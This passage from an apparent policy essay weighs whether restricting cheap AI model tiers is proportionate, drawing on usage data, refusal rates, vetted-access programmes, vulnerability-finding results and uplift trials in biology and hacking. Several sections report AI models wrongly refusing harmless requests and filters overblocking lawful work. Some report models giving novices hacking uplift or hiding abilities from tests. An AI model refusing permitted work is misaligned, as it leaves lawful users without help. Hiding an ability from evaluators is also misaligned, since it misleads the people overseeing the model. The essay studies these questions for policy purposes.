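| OpenAI spending through Ramp | 23% (Sol) | 77% |
| Anthropic tokens bought through Ramp | 6% (Fable 5) | 94% |
| Anthropic spending through Ramp | 11.4% (Fable 5) | 88.6% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | About 16% | About 84% |

None of these figures measures Luna's use alone. OpenAI's other 75% includes Terra and older models such as GPT-5.5, which costs as much as Sol. Ramp's sample over-represents technology firms, and OpenRouter misses customers who buy directly from a developer. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* also warns against judging small models by OpenRouter's data, which leave out copies people run themselves. Still, all the figures show that most use is below the top tier, and that share is growing. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for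 the trillion-dollar AI boom* that frontier models fell from about 53% of usage on Ramp in early August to 45% by September. Ramp's chief economist said companies were steering employees towards Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet. Those are mid-tier models, so the evidence is stronger for cheaper models in general than for the very cheapest.

In July, the median firm in Ramp Economics Lab's data spent $11.95 per employee on AI, while the top 1% spent $7,400. At June prices, $11.95 would pay for about 1,500 summaries of a 5,000-token report with Luna but only 300 with Sol, a price difference that firms in the top 1% could easily afford.

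Lawful users can switch models, just as attackers can. If a free open model is nearly as good as Luna, a small firm can use it instead, and g is small. Anyone who argues that a restriction does not hinder attackers but greatly harms lawful users has to explain the difference. Lawful firms may partly be tied to their suppliers by contracts, privacy duties and software they have already tested. Roytburg reported that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform used open-source or Chinese models, although attackers were already using them. But the low figure could also mean that American models are cheap enough that few firms have looked elsewhere. By September Luna cost less than some Chinese open models, according to OpenAI's finance chief, so losing it would have hurt lawful users more then than in June.

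Automated use raises f. A person whose request is blocked can rephrase it, but a program may stop. If a filter wrongly blocks one request in 1,000 and a job needs 200 requests, 18% of jobs will hit at least one block. Businesses that send requests through their own software don't get the retry option that ChatGPT and Codex offer, so they have to build their own fallback, which is harder for a small firm.

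### Delay

During a delay, users go without the new model's improvements over what they use in the meantime. How much that matters depends partly on how soon the next model arrives. Tunguz found a median gap of about 3.5 months between large improvements in the best available model. The 13-day June gate was 12% of that interval, and a 30-day review would be 28%. If OpenAI would have launched Luna's successor on the same date anyway, Luna could have been its newest cheap model for only 88 days, even without the gate. The gate took up 13 of those days, and a 30-day review would have taken up about a third of them.

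The financial loss can be modest. At the June prices, a firm that processes a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month would have paid $1,600 a month for Luna and $8,000 for GPT-5.5, so using GPT-5.5 for thirteen days would have cost it about $2,800 extra. If Claude Haiku 4.5 was good enough, the firm would have paid $1,500 a month and lost only the effort of switching. Only firms that needed something Haiku couldn't do, or that couldn't easily leave OpenAI, lost much from the June delay.

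Free ChatGPT users lost little or nothing from the June gate, because OpenAI did not give them Luna until August. The gate could have hurt them only by delaying that update. A gate on the August update itself would have harmed them much more. In OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default. If one answer in ten had contained an error before, Luna would have removed 62,000 faulty answers from every million. OpenAI chose difficult questions for this test, so the gain in ordinary use is uncertain, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a much smaller gain would prevent many faulty answers.

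Developers seem to recover from a short delay. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reported that the government's limits on Fable were the main reason Anthropic's revenue growth weakened in June, and that growth had since rebounded. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the quarter that began with the general release of GPT-5.6. But customers who paid more or got worse answers during a delay do not recover those losses.

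### Overblocking

In July OpenAI reported in a system card that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and that they can cause friction for benign users. In biology, the same card shows that GPT-5.5 wrongly refused 8.3% of harmless, low-risk requests about advanced topics, compared with 2.2% for Terra and 1.1% for Sol and Luna.

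These results are compatible because they concern different subjects and different safeguards. The biology test counts only the model's own refusals, not the monitors around it, while the tenfold figure is for Sol's cyber safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse fewer biology questions and also put a stricter filter on hacking.

Even within one subject, a newer model can refuse fewer harmless questions than an older one and still leave more people without an answer, because its monitor blocks more. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a harmless question. The older model refuses 83 of them, and its monitor blocks 1% of the rest, so 92 people get no answer. The newer model refuses only 11, but its stricter monitor blocks 10% of the rest, so 110 people get no answer.

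To calculate the harm from overblocking, an analyst needs the false-positive rate, the share of lawful requests that the whole system blocks. OpenAI has published the share of harmful test cases that its monitor catches, but not the false-positive rate. Even a low rate can matter because most requests are lawful. If 1,000 out of a million cybersecurity requests are malicious, and a filter blocks 80% of those and 1% of the lawful ones, it stops 800 malicious requests and almost 10,000 lawful ones.

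Some of the tenfold increase may be real misuse that earlier safeguards missed. But OpenAI found that its reasoning monitor performed about as well as the one for GPT-5.5 on difficult test cases. This suggests much of the increase comes from stricter rules or from the new classifiers on Sol, which may flag more requests of every kind.

Axios reported in August that many cybersecurity defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login check.

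| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI wants to refuse most such requests from the public, so these figures are not overblocking rates. They do show that Daybreak Blue, the lower level of vetted access, helps little with this kind of work. Blue removes the outer filters, but Sol's training still leads it to refuse. A defender who needs a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious has to qualify for Daybreak Red.

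Luna probably blocks fewer cyber requests than Sol, since it lacks the extra classifiers and OpenAI made the tenfold claim only about Sol. But Luna has more users, so it could still refuse many harmless requests in total. If 500 million people used Luna and one in 1,000 asked it a harmless question about advanced biology each week, the July version's 1.1% refusal rate would mean 5,500 wrongful refusals a week. OpenAI's August system card includes repeat tests of dangerous biology requests but no result for harmless ones, even though the new version was about to reach every free user.

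### Exclusion from vetted access

Trusted access reduces the burden of blocking only for people who can get it. Independent biologists cannot apply, and OpenAI's cyber programme restricts access for high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions. OpenAI has not published how many applicants it turns away, so the evidence that people are excluded comes from the access rules.

Restrictions based on nationality can exclude people more completely. The June order on Fable and Mythos applied to every foreign national, with no way to qualify. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its progress report on the programme that gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would work with "US and allied governments" to add partners. A hospital in a non-allied country may face the same criminals as one in Ohio, but it has less chance of getting the best tools against them.

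Applying is also a greater burden for small firms, because much of the work is the same whatever the firm's size. Suppose an application takes ten hours of staff time at $50 an hour. For a firm with 20 employees that spends the median $11.95 a month on AI for each of them, the $500 cost is about two months of its AI budget. A firm of the same size in the top 1% of spenders would spend $500 on AI in a few hours. Many small firms will sensibly not apply, and they will not appear in any count of rejections.

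OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Accenture build its models into security products and managed services, according to Axios. A small firm that already buys one of these services could get better protection without applying for access to the models itself. Independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software usually have no such supplier, so they depend more on what ordinary models will do for them.

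### Lost defence

When a restriction stops defenders from repairing software, the people who use that software also lose protection. OpenAI argues that this loss outweighs the harm from attackers having the same tools. It calls broad access to cyber abilities "currently a net positive" because its models tested better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking hardened targets. But it also warns that the defenders' opportunity may narrow as models get better at attacking.

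The test results are not enough to support that conclusion. Attackers can choose targets that are not hardened, and OpenAI's own threat analysis describes significant gains in finding and exploiting flaws in such targets, potentially at scale. A model that finds flaws well also helps whichever side acts first. Broad access makes people safer only if enough defenders use the models and then fix the flaws they find.

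Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. But Mozilla had vetted access, so its success supports selective access at least as much as general release. Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary commercial model, provides better evidence for broad access. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used the model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code.

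Repairs to open-source software have gone much more slowly. Volunteers maintain much of it, and they have to check each report before writing a patch. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. In October Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, because it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports a similar view from outside experts.

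The security company VulnCheck has tracked the results. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted just 15 new fixes in two months, during which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's own dashboard and found more fixes. VulnCheck had used the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. Garrity had noted the same mismatch in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so both counts can be compared over time.

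| Anthropic's open-source findings | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings, most of them unchecked | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, fixed or still open | 2,298 | 5,083 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched according to the dashboard | 421 | 629 |

By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in those two months, about fourteen times VulnCheck's figure. Anthropic reported almost 2,800 more flaws to them over the same period, so reports outnumbered patches on either count. The gap may shrink, because many of the reports were recent and the industry normally allows 90 days for a repair. The figures also leave out what Microsoft, Cisco and other partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic's numbers also show a backlog.

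Many reports also turn out to have little value. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck knew of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. This could mean that most of the flaws were unimportant or that defenders fixed them in time.

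How much restricting a cheap model harms defence depends on which stage of the work the model speeds up. Suppose models find 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 100. A restriction that cuts the findings to 800 removes almost no protection, provided the 100 most serious flaws are still among them. A restriction on a tool that would have let maintainers repair 120 prevents 20 repairs a month. A cheap model could help sort reports, spot duplicates and draft patches at a price volunteers can afford. Nobody has published a measurement of how much Luna helps with this work. Until someone does, OpenAI's claim of a net gain is plausible for companies that repair their own code but unproven for open-source software.

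### When the risk of catastrophe outweighs these costs

Supporters of a restriction can reply that most of these costs are small and temporary, while a catastrophe is permanent. A firm that waits two weeks for Luna can carry on afterwards, but nobody can undo a pandemic. The reply is sound if the restriction makes the catastrophe sufficiently less likely. With L as the loss from the catastrophe and Δp as the fall in its yearly probability, the restriction is worth its cost on this ground alone only if

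Δp × L > C

A restriction that costs $20 million a year is justified only if it lowers the yearly probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than two in a million. In the earlier biology example, the yearly probability was one in 100,000, and the filter lowered it by only 0.5 in a million because most of the blocked misuse continued elsewhere. That reduction is worth $5 million a year, which justifies a narrow filter that costs lawful users $1 million a year but not a gate that costs them $20 million. Someone who puts the loss at $100 trillion would accept both. People who agree that the catastrophe would be irreversible can therefore still disagree about the gate, depending on how large they think the loss would be and how easily they think blocked users can turn to other models.

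The reply is much weaker for ordinary cybercrime, where victims can usually recover and attackers have other tools. It is stronger for a short delay during which testers expect to learn something. If they may discover within two weeks that a model is far more dangerous than it seemed, a delay that does little harm keeps open the option of withholding it. An open-ended restriction with no planned tests lacks that advantage.

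Some losses to lawful users are also permanent. A patient may act on a wrong answer from an older model, or criminals may shut down a hospital through a flaw that a defender would have repaired. If a vaccine laboratory cannot get vetted access, a filter on virus experiments may make one kind of pandemic less likely while slowing the response to another.

Temporary restrictions also add up if they apply to every release. With a major improvement every 3.5 months, a 13-day delay each time would leave the public without the newest model for about 45 days a year, and a 30-day review would do so for more than 100 days.

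## Evidence that would show a restriction is proportionate, with a worked assessment

The formula for weighing a restriction has four inputs, and nobody has published all four for any model. A fair judge would ask for five kinds of evidence to estimate them.

| Evidence | Favours restricting the cheap tier | Counts against restricting it |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Novices with the cheap model do clearly better than novices with the best free model | The two groups do about equally well in a trial large enough to detect a difference that matters |
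| Cost per success | Harmful tasks cost far less with the cheap tier than with any free model | A free model costs about the same, or the difference is trivial to an attacker |
| Audit of blocked requests | Few blocks hit lawful work, and those users soon find another way | Most blocks hit lawful work, and much of it stops |
| Misuse before and after release | Misuse rises among people who got the model but not among people still waiting | Misuse changes equally in both groups |
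| Written case that the model lacks the ability | Independent testers find the ability | The case survives serious attempts to refute it |

### Trials in which novices do laboratory work

A randomised trial measures uplift most directly. Organisers randomly assign people to different tools, set everyone the same harmless task, and have assessors grade the results without knowing who used which tool. A trial for Luna would need three groups: one using Luna, one using the best free model, and one using only web search. Comparing Luna with web search gives its uplift over the tools of 2021, which are OpenAI's baseline for the High threshold in biology. Comparing Luna with the free model gives its marginal risk, which determines how much harm a restriction can prevent.

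No published trial has all three groups. The largest in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had two. In that trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from a genetic sequence. Half could use only the web, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

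The AI group did better at most intermediate steps. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the web-only group. Combining all the tasks, the team estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results make a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but are consistent with anything from no effect to a substantial one.

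Even that limited reassurance may be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials for a DNA assembly task. In their last attempt, 27 of them used the wrong pieces of DNA and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who got both right, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given incorrect advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial with them could find more uplift.

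AI helps novices far more with answering questions than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. OpenAI's proxy tests are much closer to these problems than to the tasks in the laboratory trial, so Luna's results on those tests probably overstate how much it would help a novice in the laboratory.

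*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study, gives another reason for caution about such tests. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used web search, a second used an unreleased Amazon model, and a third used web search first and then the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools the writers had used. In all four fields, they rated a good share of the model's instructions (19% in biology) as equal to an expert's.

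The team had decided in advance what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people started from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Expert-quality answers in biology did not make plans materially better than web search did. The study tested plans on paper, though, and nobody can safely check whether such a plan would work.

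A trial of Luna would be affordable. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a participant, according to one of its organisers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. If 6% of novices succeed with a free model, a new trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21% with Luna. Three groups of that size would cost about $3 million at the same rate, and probably less, because most of the costs are fixed. Detecting a rise to only 12% would take about 350 people in each group.

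Experts can also use a trial's results to forecast harm, but the forecast depends on their judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If the yearly probability of a $10 trillion outbreak were one in 100,000, doubling it would add $100 million a year to expected harm. A judge would still have to ask how much of that increase would remain if people could use every model except Luna.

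### Trials in hacking

The best trial of whether AI helps less skilled people hack found little uplift in 2025. The research organisation RAND ran it for AISI, and Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. All 157 participants were set three simulated attacks, and half were given AI tools. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills, but the study's estimates were generally not statistically significant.

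That finding was out of date within months. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs by itself, on the same challenges. With Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour from simple instructions that required no real hacking knowledge. The earlier trial had shown what people could do with the chatbots of 2025, but by April 2026 the models no longer needed much help from people.

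A small trial from China is the most relevant to cheap tiers. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience of testing networks for weaknesses. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open model whose name suggests a light, fast version, while the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network.

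| Result | With the model | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| People who found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who strayed beyond the authorised targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

This trial suggests that a light model can give people real help with hacking, which is a reason to take the risk from cheap tiers seriously. But attackers already have this model, so the result also weakens the case for restricting a closed one. Justifying a restriction on Luna would need evidence that people are much better at hacking with Luna than with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

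None of these trials isolated a cheap closed tier:

| Trial | People | Comparison | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Several models or web only | OpenAI's o4-mini was available, but has no separate result |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Several models or web only | The same |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 | One model or web search | None; it was a frontier model |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Several models or no AI | None; the lowest tier was the mid-range Sonnet 3.7 |
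| Yu and colleagues | 40 | One model or no AI | Probably, but a free one |

The missing comparison is feasible, because researchers have already randomly assigned people to two different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus did in eight. The same design could compare people using Luna with people using the best free model as they attack a practice network, which would give a direct estimate of Luna's marginal risk. Measuring time as well as success helps when few people finish.

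### Cost per success for every tier

Trials with people are slow, so developers should also run every tier and the best free model on the same attacks without human help. Testers should repeat the comparison at several levels of reasoning effort and report results for weak and hardened targets separately.

The RAND retest comes closest to this. Model fees for all its challenges totaled less than $20, which shows that simple attacks can be cheap. But its published summary does not separate Sonnet from the more expensive Opus, and the test included no small or free models, so it does not show which model an attacker would be worse off without.

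Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model build on the progress of another, which saved time and money. Testing each tier alone would miss this. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each costing $1 with a flagship and 10 cents with a cheap tier, and only one step needs the flagship. Using both models costs $1.90 instead of $10. Restricting the flagship stops the attack, while restricting the cheap tier only raises the cost of the attack to $10. The developer should test combinations before deciding which tier to restrict.

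### Audits of wrongly blocked requests

An audit of a filter starts with a random sample of the requests it blocked. Independent experts judge whether each was lawful and harmless, without knowing which model the user had chosen. If a filter blocks 50,000 cybersecurity requests in a week and the experts find 360 of 400 sampled requests legitimate, about 45,000 of the blocks were mistakes, give or take 1,500. If users made five million legitimate cybersecurity requests that week, the false-positive rate was about 0.9%. The auditors should also ask a sample of blocked users what they did next, because a block that makes someone spend ten seconds rephrasing does far less harm than one that makes them abandon a repair.

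OpenAI could do much of this before a release. In July, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and used the results to predict how often Sol would break content rules in ordinary use. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. It ran this simulation only for Sol, and looked for harmful answers. Running Luna's filters on the same kind of sample would show how many harmless conversations they interrupt.

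Most outside evidence on wrongful blocking is a by-product of other research. In the RAND trial, half the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those (a fifth of everyone with AI) needed at least three follow-up messages. Their research was authorised, but their tasks imitated attacks, so the developers may have intended many of the refusals. Yu and colleagues chose DeepSeek's model partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. Filtering thus helped push legitimate security researchers towards an open model, and it would probably do the same to attackers.

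### Misuse before and after release

The marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September is very weak evidence about Luna's effect, even though it followed Luna's general release on 9 July 2026. Sol and Terra went on sale the same day, so even a rise that began on 10 July would not have shown which tier was responsible. By September, attackers also had better open models and new software for running automated attacks.

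The two-month gap does not rule out a contribution from Luna either, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and some of the illegally resold access they used could have been to Luna. A rise that was likely anyway is weak evidence that Luna contributed. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 20% chance that Luna added substantially to attacks. If the autumn rise was 90% likely with such a contribution and 85% likely without it, seeing the rise should raise the judge's estimate only to about 21%.

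A better comparison would include people who do not yet have the model. When OpenAI gives its free users a new model, it could leave a randomly chosen tenth of them on the old one for a month. In an invented example, the number of accounts caught preparing attacks rises from 100 to 150 per million among users with the new model, and from 100 to 140 among those still waiting. A before-and-after comparison would attribute 50 extra accounts per million to the model. Subtracting the rise of 40 in the waiting group leaves 10. Detection has to stay the same throughout, or a better monitor will look like an increase in misuse.

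This design has limits because a criminal in the waiting group can open another account, the company sees only misuse on its own service, and the design measures attempts rather than damage. Aguirre and colleagues recommended a widely accessible database that links misuse of AI models to malicious activity online, which would help connect a suspicious account with a later break-in. If the database also recorded which tool the attacker used after a ban, it would provide the first good estimate of how many blocked attackers switch to another model.

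### A written case that a model lacks the ability

A developer can also argue that a model cannot do the harmful thing at all. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published at AISI, gives a template for this kind of "cyber inability argument". A safety case is a written argument that a risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. This format makes weak claims easier to find, whereas a list of test scores leaves readers to guess how the developer reached the conclusion.

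A case for Luna might claim that the model cannot help a criminal group with ordinary skills take over a well-defended company network for less than $10,000. OpenAI would have to identify the steps that every such attack needs, show that Luna fails at one or more of them, and explain why better prompting, extra tools or human help would not make up for the failure. This deliberately narrow claim would remove one threat from H but would not address the model's help with attacks on weak targets.

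When a model fails every attempt, the number of attempts matters a great deal. Luna's 16 straight failures on some of OpenAI's simulated networks show, with 95% confidence, only that its chance of success there was below about 17%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 straight failures.

Human help is a more serious difficulty. When Yu and colleagues ran DeepSeek's model by itself, it scored higher than the average person who used it, but it never got into the internal network. Thirteen of the 20 people working with the same model did. Anyone relying only on automated tests would have concluded that the model could not reach that network, and so would have underestimated what people could do with it.

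An inability case therefore needs both many automated attempts and a trial with people. Independent testers should also have a version of the model without safeguards and enough time to try to refute the case. If they can't refute it, the developer has no good reason to keep a designation based on that threat. Even if they do, the restriction still has to pass the other questions, because an attacker may be able to do the same with a free model.

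### A worked assessment

This example uses invented figures to compare strict access limits on two tiers of the same model family with a general release under ordinary filters.

| | Flagship | Cheap tier |
|---|---|---|
| H, yearly harm from misuse under ordinary filters | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| e, share of that misuse the gate blocks | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| s, share of blocked misuse that continues elsewhere | 0.2 | 0.8 |
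| Harm averted, H × e × (1 − s) | $640 million | $16 million |
| C, yearly cost to lawful users | $150 million | $400 million |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

The gate blocks the same share of misuse on both tiers, but it is proportionate only on the flagship, where misuse would do more damage and few attackers have an equivalent model. It is disproportionate on the cheap tier because most blocked attackers switch to an alternative and the tier has many more lawful users.

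With e at 0.8, the cheap tier breaks even when

H × (1 − s) = $400 million ÷ 0.8 = $500 million

The left side is the harm that people could do only with this model. It is currently estimated at $20 million and would have to be 25 times larger, or $500 million, for the restriction to be proportionate. If s stayed at 0.8, H would have to be $2.5 billion. At the current estimate of H, the gate would prevent only $80 million of harm even if nobody could find a substitute.

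Several smaller errors could combine to produce the same factor. If H were $500 million instead of $100 million, s were 0.5 instead of 0.8, and C were $200 million instead of $400 million, the gate would just break even. A supporter of the gate can say which of these figures is wrong and what evidence would show it.

In cybercrime, $500 million a year is equivalent to 2,500 successful attacks that each cause $200,000 in losses and that attackers could not have carried out with another tool. To make that believable, tests would have to show that the cheap tier succeeds where free models fail, or that it makes attacks affordable that otherwise would not be. Misuse data would also have to show attacks on that scale. In biology, the same sum is equivalent to adding one in 20,000 to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. A trial in which novices did far better with the cheap model than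 with the best free model would make such an estimate more credible, but the probability would still rest on expert judgement.

The gate's failure on the cheap tier doesn't mean that every restriction there would fail. With s at 0.8, a narrow filter that blocked half of the $100 million of misuse would avert $10 million of harm, so it would be worth having if it cost lawful users less than $10 million. Since the gate costs $400 million a year, spending $3 million on a trial before deciding whether to keep it would make sense.

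### Keeping a restriction proportionate over time

The proportionality of a restriction should be assessed separately for each tier. In the example, restricting the whole family passes, averting $656 million of harm at a cost of $550 million, even though restricting the cheap tier fails. Restricting the cheap tier would make sense only if its release raised the flagship's s from 0.2 to at least 0.68. A developer that restricts both tiers for this reason should publish the test that supports this claim.

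Whoever imposes a restriction should also publish the reasons for it, including the threat, the test results and the milder measure that fell short. If the tests have to stay secret, as with the US government's classified benchmark, an independent assessor should check them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes federally funded research centres as assessors and notes that they do not depend on money from the developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper concedes that an extra assessor takes time. For a cheap model with a short life, the assessor would therefore need a deadline.

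An expiry date matters even for a restriction that passes easily at first. The flagship gate in the example breaks even when s reaches about 0.81. If s rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 over seven months as open models catch up, the gate starts to do more harm than good after about six months, even though the flagship has not changed. A restriction should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the authority or company behind it makes a new finding based on current evidence, as the FRONTIER Act would require for emergency orders.

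The essay for METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using simpler tests in between. This schedule suits closed models such as Luna, because a developer can tighten the safeguards later if a trial result is worrying. Luna was OpenAI's newest cheap model for less than six months, so a trial result should also cover successors that score no higher on the relevant tests. A successor that scores higher would need a new finding.

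A stated result that would lift the restriction is the hardest condition to find in practice. OpenAI gave none even for Luna's designation in biology. A usable rule might be to end a gate around Luna if a trial with 80 novices in each group produces a 95% interval that rules out an advantage of more than 10 percentage points over the best free model. If Luna gave no real advantage and about 6% of each group succeeded, such a trial would lift the gate about three times in four, and a larger trial would do so more reliably.

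Amazon has already used a rule of this kind. After its model crossed the threshold for radiological plans, the company trained it to resist the requests that had produced the uplift, strengthened its filters and repeated the test. The new version fell below the threshold. Because Amazon set the standard and assessed its own product, the same test run by outsiders would be more convincing, but retesting still gave the company a clear way to check whether its changes had worked.

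A published rule can invite gaming, which is a reason to let independent testers choose the tasks and try to bring out any hidden ability. In biology, critics may object that a restriction should not lapse just because a trial is late, since the harm could be irreversible. To address this, the rule can replace an expired restriction with a narrow filter on the dangerous questions and leave everything else open to the public.
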